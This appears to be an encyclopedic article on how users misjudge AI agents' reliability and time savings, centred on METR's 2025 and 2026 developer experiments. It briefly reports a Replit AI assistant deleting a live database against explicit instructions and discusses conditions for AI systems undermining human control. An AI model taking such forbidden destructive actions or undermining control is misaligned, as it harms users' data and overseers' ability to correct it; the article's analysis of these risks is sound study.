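# Perceived and actual reliability of AI agents in decisions to delegate

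## What it means to misjudge an AI agent

An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools to carry out a task in several steps, for example by running code, editing files or sending messages. Anyone who uses one has to decide how much work to give it and how closely to watch it. Few users have measured how well their agent performs, so most rely on an impression, which can be too generous or too harsh. Researchers studied the same problem in cockpits, control rooms and clinics long before language models existed, and much of the vocabulary for describing it comes from that work.

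Software engineering accounts for nearly half of the actions that agents took through the AI company Anthropic's public interface, according to *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), the company's study of how people use its models. Suppose an online shop charges the wrong tax on foreign orders, and a programmer describes the fault to a coding agent in two sentences. The agent searches the project, opens four files, changes two of them, runs the project's tests, edits again after one test fails, and returns a short summary of the fix. The programmer now has a changed program and a message that all tests pass, but the tests cover only domestic orders, and she does not know whether the fix is right.

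Delegation means giving an agent a task and some freedom over how to do it. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) stresses that authority and responsibility move with the work, so delegating always involves judging risk. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) distinguishes delegation from consultation. The programmer would have consulted the agent if she had asked where the fault might lie and then repaired it herself, but she delegates when she keeps the agent's fix.

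Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, rank an agent's freedom to act by the role left to the user, who may be an operator, a collaborator, a consultant, an approver or an observer. They treat autonomy as a design decision, separate from what the agent can do. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, shows why this separation makes sense. By default it asks the user's permission for each action, but the user can switch to auto-approve, which lets it act without asking each time. The switch gives the agent more autonomy without changing its skill.

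### Right on average, wrong about the case

An agent's actual reliability is the share of tasks of a given kind that it completes correctly, judged by a standard independent of the user's opinion. For the tax fix, the standard might be a set of foreign orders with known correct totals. Perceived reliability is the user's own estimate of that share. Each measure applies to only one kind of task, because an agent may repair nine in ten small faults but fail to repair most larger ones.

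Some researchers use "reliability" more broadly. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) also consider whether an agent behaves the same way twice, copes with changed conditions, fails predictably and keeps its failures small, because an average failure rate doesn't show these differences. Two agents can both fail on a fifth of their tasks, but one that always fails on the same recognisable kind of task is much easier to work with than one that fails at random.

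A user's judgments of an agent can be assessed for calibration and discrimination. Calibration is how closely the user's stated probabilities match actual frequencies. If a user is well calibrated, about 80% of the fixes they give an 80% chance of being correct should be correct. Discrimination is the ability to tell the agent's correct results from its wrong ones, regardless of how high the user's estimates are on average. As an illustration, three programmers each review the same 100 fixes, of which 80 are correct.

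| Programmer | Stated chance that a fix is right | Average estimate | Wrong fixes among the 25 she trusts least |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mira | 80% for all 100 | 80% | 5, by luck of the draw |
| Johanna | 96% for 75 fixes, 32% for 25 | 80% | 17 |
| Petra | 60% for the same 75, 10% for the same 25 | 47.5% | 17 |

Mira is perfectly calibrated but cannot identify a single bad fix. Johanna is also calibrated, and 72 of the 75 fixes she favours are right, compared with 8 of the other 25. By checking those 25, she can find 17 of the 20 failures. Petra sorts the fixes exactly as Johanna does, so she would know which ones to check, but she greatly underestimates the agent and therefore doesn't use it at all.

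The Brier score measures this as the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counting a correct fix as 1 and a wrong one as 0, so lower is better. Mira scores 0.16, Johanna 0.08 and Petra 0.19. The score equals calibration error, minus a term for discrimination, plus a term that depends only on how often the agent is right. The technical name for the calibration part is "reliability", which is unrelated to the agent's reliability. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) applies the same breakdown to people who judge whether images show blast cells, a type of immature blood cell. A single figure for how well somebody judges an agent can mislead, as in the example, where Mira beats Petra on the total score although Petra is the one who can find the mistakes.

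The split also appears in AI systems' own confidence. In some datasets in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), the AI was about as confident in its wrong answers as in its right ones. Help from the AI also doesn't necessarily improve a user's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. In the experiments of *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026), users who saw certain kinds of explanation accepted wrong answers 58% and 54% of the time, because those explanations made them more likely to accept any answer, right or wrong.

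### Trust and reliance

Trust is an attitude towards the agent, and reliance is what the user does with it. The two often don't match. A programmer with a release due tonight may ship an agent's fix despite thinking poorly of the agent, while a colleague who admires it may still write all the payment code by hand. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, describe people who distrust a system but have to use it, and others who trust one highly without ever assessing its advice. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026) cites experimental evidence that the complexity and uncertainty of a task change how much people rely on an AI system without changing their trust in it.

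Surveys of trust are therefore poor evidence about delegation, and better evidence is scarce. Raees and Papangelis narrowed 729 search results to 22 studies that objectively measured whether people relied on AI advice when they should. Twenty of the 22 used novices. This could create a selection effect, since professionals who work with an agent every day may behave quite differently.

Judging whether a user relies on AI appropriately requires two rates, as *From Process to Evidence* (2026) explains for lawyers: how often she accepts correct output and how often she catches incorrect output. Someone who accepts everything from an agent that is right nine times in ten accepts all of its correct output and catches none of its errors. She gets good results until the agent is given a task it does badly. Raees and Papangelis would call this kind of reliance compliance.

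By a stricter standard, from the automation research that *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026) reviews, trust is calibrated only when the system's trustworthiness caused it. A user who took the figure of 80% from an advertisement may happen to be correct today, but she has no reason to revise it after an update makes the agent better or worse, and agents change every few months.

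### Three things a user can misjudge

A user can misjudge how often an agent succeeds, how much time it saves her, and how well she would catch its errors. A mistake about any of these can lead to a bad decision, and she can't infer much about one from another. For example, an agent could always succeed but save her no time, if explaining the job and reading the result take as long as doing it herself.

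*Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) separates these quantities in a mathematical model and fits it to records of clinicians who diagnosed patients with and without AI. One clinician's results illustrate the difference, although the AI gave diagnostic predictions and was not an agent. A case counted as a success if the diagnosis agreed with the experts on all 14 conditions. Working alone, the clinician succeeded in 17 of 38 cases and the AI in 14. With the AI's output, the clinician succeeded in 15 and took 32% less time. The model implies from these figures that the clinician detected about 9% of the AI's errors, but this estimate is very rough because it rests on a difference of one case between the AI alone and the clinician using it. A clinician who noticed only the time saved might have missed both the drop in successes and the undetected errors.

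*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial that compared how long programmers took to complete tasks with and without AI, and asked them to estimate the difference. They thought they were faster with AI, but they were slower. The trial did not compare their beliefs about how often the agent succeeds with its actual success rate.

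### When delegating pays

How much a misjudgment matters depends on what the user stands to gain and lose. Suppose that a success saves G minutes compared with doing the job by hand, and that a failure costs L minutes, for instance in tracing the fault and starting again. If the agent succeeds with probability p, the average result of delegating is

p × G − (1 − p) × L

This is above zero, and delegating pays, when p is greater than L / (G + L).

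Suppose a successful delegation saves 40 minutes and a failed one loses 80. The threshold for delegating is then a success probability of 80 / 120, or about 0.67. A user who believes the agent succeeds with probability 0.8 expects to gain 0.8 × 40 − 0.2 × 80 = 16 minutes per task, so she delegates. If the actual probability is 0.6, the average result is 0.6 × 40 − 0.4 × 80 = −8, a loss of 8 minutes per task. This is over-delegation, which means handing over more than the agent's actual reliability justifies, given the stakes. Under-delegation means handing over less than it justifies. The table compares this case with three others.

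| Believed p | True p | Cost of failure (minutes) | Threshold | What the user expects from delegating | What delegating would bring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.60 | 80 | 0.67 | gain of 16 | loss of 8 |
| 0.50 | 0.75 | 80 | 0.67 | loss of 20 | gain of 10 |
| 0.95 | 0.75 | 80 | 0.67 | gain of 34 | gain of 10 |
| 0.95 | 0.75 | 360 | 0.90 | gain of 20 | loss of 60 |

The user who believes the agent's reliability is 0.5 does the work herself and misses a saving of 10 minutes per task. In the two lower rows, the user believes the reliability is 0.95 when it is 0.75, and only the time lost to a failure differs. When a failure loses the user 80 minutes, both figures are above the threshold, so delegating is correct. When it loses her 360 minutes, the threshold falls between the two figures, and delegating loses her an hour per task on average.

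Even when she is right to delegate, overestimating the agent's reliability leads her to check too little. Suppose a check takes 6 minutes and finds three failures in four, and a failure found this way loses her 20 minutes instead of 80. If she believes the agent's reliability is 0.95, she expects a check to save only 0.05 × 0.75 × 60, or 2.25 minutes per task. That is less than the 6 minutes it takes, so she skips it. At the true reliability of 0.75, it would save 11.25 minutes. Delegating without checks gains her 10 minutes per task, when delegating with them would gain her a little over 15.

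A good check also changes which agents are worth using. With the agent that succeeds 60% of the time, the user loses 8 minutes per task if she doesn't check its work and saves 4 if she does the six-minute check. But if she catches only one failure in four instead of three, she loses 8 minutes again. She can therefore know the agent's success rate exactly and still lose time because she overestimates her ability to spot its mistakes.

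In real decisions, failures are seldom equally harmful. Most bad fixes waste an hour, but a few do lasting harm. Rabanser and colleagues mention an AI assistant from the software company Replit that deleted a live database despite instructions forbidding it. Tomašev and colleagues want tighter limits on authority for actions that nobody can undo, and see more room for delegation where checking takes little effort. In the model of Huang and colleagues, the user's best option is to delegate everything or nothing, and a small change in ability or in the agent can switch it from one to the other, so near the threshold a slight misjudgment is enough to make the user hand over the whole job.

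### The argument that unreliable agents will get little autonomy

If people applied this rule with accurate figures, unreliable agents would get very little to do. One can build a hopeful argument about AI on that thought. Spelled out, it has three premises:

1. People's beliefs about an agent are roughly right, or experience soon makes them so.
2. What people delegate depends on those beliefs.
3. Where people keep a check on the agent, the check works.

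The conclusion is that autonomy follows real reliability, so that unreliable agents are held back.

The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay on the likely pace and risks of AI, predicts that poorly controlled AI will be "too error prone to make business sense", and that a system will have to prove itself in minor roles before anyone trusts it with consequential decisions. For example, an owner who asked a robot to get paperclips quickly would not use it again if it stole them. The essay's main commercial evidence is self-driving cars, where Waymo, with a reputation for caution, pulled ahead while Cruise lost its licence and Uber sold its self-driving unit. Some evidence about agents also fits the prediction. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* lists uncertainty about agents' reliability among the barriers to their adoption,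 though it also records that their autonomy rose sharply in 2025.

The conclusion depends on every premise. Without accurate beliefs, the user in the first row of the table expects a profit from delegating but makes a loss. Accurate beliefs don't help if she delegates for some other reason, perhaps because her manager insists or she is tired of approving every step. And a check that seldom finds anything gives her a reason to delegate work she otherwise wouldn't.

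Experience can correct a belief only if failures come to light. Car crashes are easy to notice, but the essay concedes that social media went differently because nobody could easily trace the harm to the product. It also describes a tool for predicting sepsis, made by the health-software company Epic, that seemed highly accurate in internal validation but missed two thirds of the cases in hospitals. One of the tool's inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis. The essay gives this case as a reason why hospitals and similar institutions adopt complex models slowly, but those hospitals did adopt the tool, relying on an accuracy figure that was wrong.

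The premises also allow for a person who delegates without bearing the full loss from a failure. Suppose a failure wastes 80 minutes, 40 of them the programmer's and the rest her employer's. Her own threshold is then 0.5. With an agent that succeeds 60% of the time, she gains 8 minutes per task, while she and her employer together lose 8. So she delegates to an unreliable agent even though her beliefs about it are accurate. Huang and colleagues find more generally that workers who are poor at verifying can rationally over-delegate when their interests differ from the institution's. The argument therefore requires that the people who decide bear most of the loss from failure or answer to someone who does.

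The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a broad review of the evidence, lists three conditions for a severe loss of human control: AI systems need the capability to undermine control, a propensity to use it, and a setting that gives them the opportunity. People create that setting when they decide how critical a system an agent can access, what resources it can use and which actions it may take without asking. If they give agents autonomy according to actual reliability, error-prone agents will mostly lack the opportunity, even if nobody plans for that. But an agent that does ordinary work well and has a harmful propensity would still get the opportunity, unless early trials happened to expose the propensity. According to the report, competition and the hope of an early lead can be expected to influence these decisions too, putting pressure on deployers to spend less on safeguards that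 are costly or slow to build.

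## The 2025 trial in which developers felt faster and were slower

In the first half of 2025, METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems, paid 16 experienced programmers to do their usual work, sometimes with AI and sometimes without. Their tasks took 19% longer when they could use AI, yet they believed afterwards that it had shortened the work by about 20%. Becker and colleagues, who ran the trial, published it in July 2025. Its measurement of AI tools is now out of date. The models the developers used have been replaced several times since, and METR (2026) thinks it likely that AI was speeding programmers up more by early 2026. The trial still matters here because the developers misjudged how AI affected their speed, and because they were free to decline its help on any task.

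### Sixteen developers and 246 tasks

To find regular contributors to large open-source projects, METR searched GitHub for active contributors and recruited through professional networks and online forums. Fifty-one developers filled in a first survey, about 20 had the experience and the time, and 16 took part to the end. The results exclude three others, two because their projects had paused development and one for repeatedly using AI on tasks where the rules forbade it.

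The 16 developers knew their projects well. They had contributed for five years and made 1,500 changes on average. The projects averaged about ten years old and 1.1 million lines of code. They included scikit-learn, a widely used library for machine learning, and the main compiler for the programming language Haskell. Standards were high, and another contributor usually reviewed a change before it became part of the project.

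Each developer listed real tasks, such as bugs to fix or features to add, and split large ones into pieces of two hours or less where possible. They estimated how long each task would take with AI and without it. After they had made both estimates, a simulated coin flip determined whether they could use AI on the task. They completed 136 tasks with AI allowed and 110 with AI forbidden.

The main strength of METR's design is that the developers defined each task before they knew whether they could use AI for it. Earlier studies of programmers at work had counted lines of code or completed changes. AI can raise both counts without getting more done, because it may write longer code or encourage people to split their work into smaller parts.

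METR paid developers $150 an hour. Hourly pay gave them no reason to hurry, but it applied equally to both groups of tasks. Becker and colleagues had considered a bonus for each finished task but feared that developers would split tasks into smaller pieces or lower their standards.

When AI was allowed, the developers could use any tool they liked, or none. METR gave them Cursor Pro, a code editor with a built-in AI agent, and trained them on it in a half-hour call. Most used it with Claude 3.5 Sonnet or Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which were among the best models available at the time. They used Cursor's agent in 55% of the AI-allowed tasks and its chat in 48%. The trial therefore covered both delegating work to AI and consulting it. Developers followed the agent's work closely and usually worked on one task at a time.

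### From task times to "19% longer"

The trial's measure, the change in completion time, is a ratio of averages:

S = (average time with AI allowed) / (average time with AI forbidden) − 1

An S of 0.19 means that tasks take 19% longer with AI allowed. The times cover all active work on a task, including changes a reviewer asked for.

A plain comparison of the recorded times gives a larger figure, 34% longer. But the coin had by chance put slightly harder tasks in the AI group. The developers had expected those tasks to take 116 minutes without AI, on average, against 106 minutes for the rest. To correct for this, Becker and colleagues fitted the following equation to the 246 tasks:

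log(time) = α + β × A + δ × log(forecast time without AI) + error

Here A is 1 if AI was allowed and 0 if it was not, and the forecast is a proxy for the task's difficulty. The developers made their forecasts before the coin flip, so whether AI was allowed could not have affected the forecasts. For tasks of equal difficulty, e^β is the ratio of the time with AI to the time without it. The estimate of β is about 0.17, which gives a ratio of 1.19, or 19% longer with AI. The 95% confidence interval runs from 2% longer to 39% longer.

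### Right about the tasks, wrong about the AI

Becker and colleagues also asked 34 experts in economics and 54 in machine learning to predict the result, and everyone expected AI to save time. The experts had read a description of the design and the projects, and could earn up to $50 or $100 for accurate predictions.

| Source of the figure | Change in completion time with AI allowed |
|---|---|
| Developers, before the tasks | 24% shorter |
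| Developers, after the trial | 20% shorter |
| Economics experts | 39% shorter |
| Machine learning experts | 38% shorter |
| Measured result | 19% longer |

For a task that takes 100 minutes without AI, the developers' estimate after the trial implies 80 minutes with it. The measured ratio implies 119 minutes, about one and a half times as long as they thought. They gave this estimate in a single answer about the whole trial, and some exit interviews took place up to six weeks after the last task, so memory may have affected it. Even so, their average estimate was only four percentage points closer to the measured result than their forecast, which had been off by 43 points.

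METR (2025) considers the evidence for this gap stronger than the evidence for the slowdown itself. The published interval shows why. On the equation's logarithmic scale, the measured effect is about five standard errors from a saving of 20% but only a little over two from zero, so a true effect close to zero is hard to exclude. METR therefore considered headlining the trial "Developers Overestimate Speedup". It chose to headline the slowdown because it trusted the measurement and because playing down a result that conflicted with its expectations could have misled readers if those expectations were wrong.

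The developers were much better at judging which tasks would take longer. Their forecasts correlated with the actual times at 0.64 for tasks with AI allowed and 0.59 for tasks without it, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship, so they did this about equally well in both groups. But an error that changes every forecast by the same proportion doesn't affect the correlation. If each task with AI had taken exactly one and a half times as long as forecast, the correlation for those tasks would have been 1, and the developers would still have been wrong about whether AI helped.

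The developers also had some idea of where AI would be most useful. Becker and colleagues found no slowdown on the third of tasks with the largest forecast savings, 33% or more. The smaller the saving a developer had forecast, the larger the slowdown was. The developers therefore showed some discrimination between tasks, but they were poorly calibrated because they overestimated the time AI would save. Petra, the programmer who sorts an agent's fixes well but underrates the agent, makes the same kind of error in the opposite direction. The comparison between thirds rests on small groups, and Becker and colleagues warn against relying on any single comparison like this. If the pattern is real, the developers could have avoided most of the slowdown by using AI only where they expected it to save the most time.

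Although the developers had timed every task themselves, they still believed that AI had made them faster. Nobody does the same task twice, once with AI and once without, so a developer can only compare different tasks, and these vary enormously in length. The width of the published interval gives a rough idea of how much this matters. If AI made no difference and a developer had done eight tasks with it and eight without, chance alone could make the AI tasks look anywhere from about 45% shorter to about 80% longer, even after she allowed for the difficulty of each task. That range is far too wide for her to notice a 19% slowdown.

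Becker and colleagues estimate that AI slowed down 75% of the developers. The rest may have appeared faster by chance rather than because they had found a better way to use it. By the same calculation, roughly three in ten would have appeared faster even if AI had made tasks take 19% longer for every developer.

This result is a problem for the idea that experience soon corrects people's beliefs about an agent. The developers watched the AI work, rejected much of what it wrote and recorded their hours, but they still misjudged its effect on their speed, which they could not observe from their own work.

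### Where the time went

METR had asked the developers to record their screens. Its staff and paid labellers went through 143 hours of video, 29% of the time the developers had worked, and noted what the developers were doing to within about ten seconds. After removing faulty recordings, Becker and colleagues had 74 tasks to analyse, 44 of them with AI allowed.

With AI, the developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking for information, and instead spent time writing prompts, waiting for the AI, and reading and fixing its output. Reviewing and cleaning up AI output took about 9% of their time, and waiting about 4%. They were also idle somewhat more. In *Not So Fast*, an analysis based on early access to the study, Newman (2025) notes that comparing shares hides part of the difference, because the AI tasks also took longer overall. He estimates that testing took about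 the same number of minutes with AI as without, and that the moderate time saved on coding and research was less than the time spent prompting, waiting and reviewing.

These recordings probably understate the problem. The labellers started with the shortest videos, and Newman reports that many of the tasks with the largest slowdowns are missing from the analysis.

Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations for the slowdown. They found evidence for five, evidence against six, and unclear or no evidence for the other ten. One of the five is over-optimism about AI, which may have led developers to use it where it slowed them down. The other four concern how well the AI, the projects and the developers suited one another.

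The AI's output was often not good enough. In usage data from 13 of the 16 developers, they accepted fewer than 44% of Cursor's suggestions. All of the developers said they had to modify AI code, and 56% said they often made major changes to it. One spent at least an hour trying to solve a problem with AI before he threw the result away and did the job by hand.

The acceptance rate gives a rough idea of how much time a successful suggestion had to save, though it doesn't measure the AI's actual reliability, because it reflects the developers' own judgment and much of the code they accepted still needed work. If 44% of suggestions succeed, asking for them saves time overall only when a success saves at least 1.27 times as much time as a failure wastes. At 39%, the acceptance rate that Newman gives, a success must save nearly 1.6 times as much. Most of these developers read everything carefully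 before rejecting it, so they lost considerable time on each failure.

The projects' high standards made success harder. In preliminary tests, Becker and colleagues found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet agents working alone could often write the core of a solution for some of these projects, but typically left out documentation or important tests, or broke style rules. Code like this may look nearly finished when it first runs, but the developer still has to do the remaining work.

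Several developers also reported that the AI did worse in large files and complicated parts of a project. It sometimes changed code unrelated to the task, and they had to find and undo those changes.

Much of what a contributor needs to know about an old project isn't written down. One developer explained that an odd-looking line of code had to stay because it kept the software compatible with older data. The model lacked this kind of knowledge, which he had gained from experience and found hard to put into a prompt. Another developer compared the AI to a new contributor who makes edits in the wrong place.

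Finally, the developers were already expert at their work, and AI slowed them down more on the kinds of task they knew best and on those for which they needed little documentation. The maintainer of one specialised part of a project said there was "no way agent mode can do better than me". The developers were more positive about AI on unfamiliar tasks. One who had never worked with Git hooks, small programs that run automatically when someone saves a change, estimated that the job would have taken three hours more without AI. This estimate may be too high, since developers in the trial overestimated how much time AI saved them.

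### Objections and replies

The trial had only sixteen developers, and the lower end of the interval is close to zero. Recht (2025) argues in *Are developers finally out of a job* that the error bars mean little, because the same people worked under both conditions and chose the order of their tasks, so one task could affect the next. A developer might do the AI tasks last, when tired, or get better at using the tool along the way. Recht also objects that the equation assumes the same effect for everyone.

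Random assignment allows a fair estimate of the average effect even if AI helps some people and hinders others. Becker and colleagues obtained similar results with several other equations. Most of their alternative methods for calculating the confidence interval also gave similar widths, though one that treats both developers and tasks as random samples gave a somewhat wider interval. They cannot rule out that developers saved the AI tasks for last, although none reported doing so.

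Recht asked METR to release the time for each task so that others could check the analysis, and METR has published task-level data. Reinhart (2025), in *Effect of AI on programming productivity*, turns the data into a statistics exercise with nine variables, including the forecasts and the actual times. This version leaves out the dates and order of the tasks, so students can use it to test most of Recht's doubts but not the one about order. Recht does accept that people are far too optimistic about what AI tools do for productivity.

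*Modelling variation in the METR uplift study*, a 2026 reanalysis, estimates what would happen if other researchers repeated the trial with different people and projects. A single trial cannot show how much results vary between trials, so the reanalysis estimates that variation from collections of medical and economic experiments, and also tries a very broad assumption about it. Depending on which of these it uses, the probability that AI slowed developers down on average across such trials is between 66% and 79%. For METR's own trial, the estimated slowdown hardly changes and its interval stays above zero. The evidence that these 16 developers were slower is therefore much stronger than the evidence that others would have been.

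More than half of the developers had never used Cursor before the trial. Simon Willison (2025) suggested on his weblog that AI tools take far longer to learn than people expect, and that the trial mainly measured developers who were still learning. The only participant who had reported more than 50 hours with Cursor was among the fastest with AI.

Becker and colleagues found no clear improvement over the first 50 hours of use, and the slowdown remained even when they excluded up to the first eight AI tasks from each developer. The evidence from the one experienced user has also weakened. After publication, a second participant told them that he had misreported his experience and had used Cursor for more than 100 hours before the trial. AI had slowed him down, and including his tasks changes the estimate for users with more than 50 hours of experience from about 25% less time per task with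 AI to roughly no change.

Nate Rush, one of the trial's authors, replied to Willison that some earlier studies had found gains among people with no more experience with their tools than the trial's participants had. The experts who predicted large time savings had also known how little experience the participants had. He added that heavy users of AI may get worse at working without it, which would make AI appear to help them more even if it had not improved. But he agreed that some skills might take hundreds of hours to learn, and that the trial provided little evidence about those.

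Willison's objection may explain part of the slowdown, but it doesn't explain why the developers believed they were faster. If they were slow because they were still learning to use the tool, they didn't notice the effect. Many people who decide how much to delegate are in the same position, because their tool is often new to them or has recently changed.

The developers timed themselves, but errors in their records would matter only if they differed between the two groups of tasks. Becker and colleagues checked the reported times against the length of the screen recordings. On the tasks with recordings, the slowdown was 25% by the video and 24% by the developers' own figures. For 27 tasks that had not been through review, the researchers had to estimate the time for later corrections, so they tried extreme assumptions in both directions. The slowdown ranged from 14% to 23%.

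**The developers may have done more work with AI.** They may have spent the additional time writing extra tests or adding features. They did write 47% more lines of code with AI, relative to how long the tasks were expected to take, but this difference could easily be due to chance, and AI code is often wordy. Developers who said their tasks had grown with AI were also slowed down less than the others, which is the opposite of what we would expect if extra work caused the slowdown.

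The developers also knew which tasks allowed AI and might have worked harder on the others to outperform it. Newman notes that such an effect should fade as the novelty wears off, which did not happen.

**These projects are unusual**, as Becker and colleagues acknowledge. They write that their 16 participants do not represent most programmers, and that their results are consistent with large gains on small new projects or in code that a developer doesn't know. In an earlier experiment that they cite, people wrote a simple web server from scratch, and those with AI were 56% faster. People who relied heavily on AI may also have chosen not to take part in the trial because they didn't want to do half their work without it. Becker and colleagues could not rule this out, and one participant said afterwards that he would probably not join another such trial for this reason.

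The 19% figure therefore applies to expert programmers working on mature projects with the tools of early 2025. The overestimate may be more widespread, since the economists and machine learning researchers made a larger one than the developers did, even though they had no personal experience of the work to mislead them. METR expects the gap between belief and measurement to carry over to other settings more readily than the size of the slowdown.

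### Free to leave the AI alone

Developers did not have to use AI on the tasks where it was allowed. Becker and colleagues argue that a developer who wants to finish quickly, and who can tell which tasks AI will slow down, would do those tasks by hand, so allowing AI should not make her slower. The slowdown they found is therefore evidence about how developers decide to delegate. In the 44 labelled recordings of AI-allowed tasks, developers went without AI in only 16.4%.

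The developers decided separately whether to ask the AI for something and whether to keep what it produced. They were strict about what they kept. Three quarters said they read every line of AI code they used, they rejected more than half of Cursor's suggestions, and the work they submitted seemed about as good with AI as without. But they continued to ask the AI for work despite its frequent failures. A developer can know that most suggestions are useless and still believe, wrongly in this trial, that the good ones make up for the rest.

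Part of the heavy use came from the trial itself. Newman groups the tasks by how developers later described their use of AI. Those who had used it as they normally would accounted for 70 tasks, those who had been experimenting for 119, and those who had used it as much as possible for 57. So more than two thirds of the tasks came from developers who said they were not working quite as usual, even though METR had told them to use AI only as far as it helped. Developers who used AI normally were slowed down less, but they were not faster with it either. Their choices are the best guide to everyday delegation, but they cover only 70 tasks, some of them done without AI.

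The developers may also have chosen to give up some speed for easier work. One said that a task with AI "felt like less effort", though other participants noticed no difference in effort. Newman observes that correcting code is often less tiring than writing it, and that time spent waiting can be a rest. After the trial, 69% of the developers kept using Cursor. Becker and colleagues doubt that they did so only because they mistakenly believed it made them faster, and list trading speed for ease among the explanations they can neither confirm nor rule out.

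People delegate for reasons other than performance, and ease is a reasonable one, but it cannot explain the answers in the exit survey. A person who knowingly accepts slower work in return for less effort would say that AI had made her slower, and on average these developers said it had made them faster. Ease may have contributed to the mistake if they took work that felt light for work that went quickly, though the trial did not test this. For someone who finds the work much more pleasant with AI, an extra 19 minutes on a 100-minute task may well be worth it, but the developers never weighed that tradeoff because they thought they were saving 20 minutes.

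## Whether people still overestimate the time AI saves

Coding agents in late 2026 are far better than those in METR's 2025 trial, so the 19% slowdown measured in that trial doesn't describe them. On SWE-bench, a test in which a model must resolve real problems from open-source Python projects, the best score was about 2% in October 2023. *Vibe Coding* (Michels, Abu Ghazaleh and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on AI-written software, reports that the best score on a cleaned-up version had reached 95% by June 2026. The Decoder reports that Claude writes over 90% of Anthropic's code, and that the company rates this code roughly as good as its engineers' own. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, published by METR researchers Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues in November 2026, adds that these capabilities are getting harder to measure.

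People don't necessarily judge agents more accurately as the agents improve. A programmer who thinks AI cut a job from 100 minutes to 30, when the job actually took 60, overestimates the saving, even though she did save 40 minutes. Another who hasn't revised the opinion she formed in early 2025 may now expect AI to save less time than it does.

### METR's second experiment

METR began a second experiment in August 2025 and published the results in February 2026. Ten of the original 16 developers returned and 47 new ones joined, some of them from smaller and newer projects. As before, METR decided at random whether developers could use AI for each task they had described. It collected data on more than 800 tasks.

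| Developers | Change in completion time with AI allowed | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 trial (16) | 19% longer | 2% longer to 39% longer |
| Second experiment, returning (10) | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| Second experiment, new (47) | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

The estimate for the original developers went from tasks taking 19% longer with AI to taking 18% less time, although Michels and colleagues write that it stayed essentially unchanged. But both new intervals include zero, and METR calls the data an unreliable signal of how much AI helps.

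The main reason is that a growing share of developers refused to take part because they did not want to do half of their tasks without AI. These developers probably expected the most from AI, so the experiment lacks some of the people AI may help most.

Between 30% and 50% of the developers who did take part told METR that they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided issues that AI could finish in two hours but would take 20 hours by hand. This had already happened to some extent in the 2025 trial. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, a participant describes holding back tasks that seemed too important or daunting to risk doing without AI.

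Even a few missing tasks can make a large difference. Suppose the new developers held back one task in ten, and AI would have cut the time for those tasks by 80%. If all tasks take equally long by hand, the average saving across all of them is

0.9 × 4% + 0.1 × 80% = 11.6%

This is almost three times the measured saving. But the calculation assumes that developers know where AI saves the most time. If AI would have saved little on the tasks they held back, leaving those tasks out would hardly matter. The 2025 developers had some idea of where AI would help, which supports METR's view that its new estimates are probably a lower bound. METR also notes that only a minority of developers and tasks seem to be missing, which limits the error.

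METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, so developers gave up less money by refusing. It concluded from interviews and surveys that developers refused mainly because they expected more from AI, but the lower pay probably contributed.

Some developers were less likely to finish a task if it was randomly assigned to be done without AI, and one finished none of those tasks. If they gave up on the slowest ones, the tasks they did finish make working without AI look faster than it is.

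Agents also made it harder to record working time. Suppose a developer spends 10 minutes instructing an agent, does unrelated work for 40 minutes while it runs, and then spends 10 minutes checking the result. She could log 60 minutes or 20. If she logs 60, the experiment doesn't count the other work she did. Some developers also said they took on different kinds of tasks when they had an agent, or that the quality of the finished work differed, and completion times don't reflect either change.

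The refusals show how much developers want to use AI, but they are weaker evidence that it saves time. METR paid by the hour, so developers lost no pay if a task took longer by hand. One developer compared working without AI to walking across a city after getting used to taking an Uber. A developer from the 2025 trial hesitated to return because "I really like using AI!" Developers may feel this way because AI saves them hours or because it makes their work more pleasant.

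The refusals also make false beliefs harder to correct, because the people most convinced that AI saves them time may be the least willing to work without it and find out how long the work takes by hand. METR is considering shorter experiments with higher pay, or a fixed set of tasks so that developers cannot choose what to submit. It could also have some developers always use AI and others never use it, but then even more of them might refuse.

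The second experiment therefore doesn't settle whether developers still overestimate the time AI saves. Some of them reported very large speedups, but METR gives no average estimate to compare with the measured times. A few months later, the 2025 trial was the only study METR knew of that had compared people's beliefs with the results of a field experiment, using the same people and the same measure.

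### Small tasks with a chatbot

*The efficiency-gain illusion* (Yu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) directly compares expected and actual time savings on much smaller tasks, in three studies with 2,691 participants in total. The 24 tasks included adding numbers, finding a spelling mistake and writing a thank-you note. Each type of task had an easy and a harder version, and all of them took less than five minutes by hand. The AI was a chatbot running GPT-4o, an OpenAI model released in 2024, not an agent.

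In one study, 600 people predicted how long the tasks would take by hand and with help. Another sample of 1,001 people did the tasks, either by hand or with the chatbot, as a random draw determined. Yu and colleagues say that there is a speedup illusion when

t̂_H − t̂_A > t_H − t_A

Here t_H is the average time by hand, t_A is the average time with AI, and hats mark predictions. The left side is the saving people expect, and the right side is the saving they get.

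| | By hand | With AI | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted | 99.0 seconds | 43.3 seconds | 55.7 seconds |
| Actual | 93.7 seconds | 86.2 seconds | 7.5 seconds |

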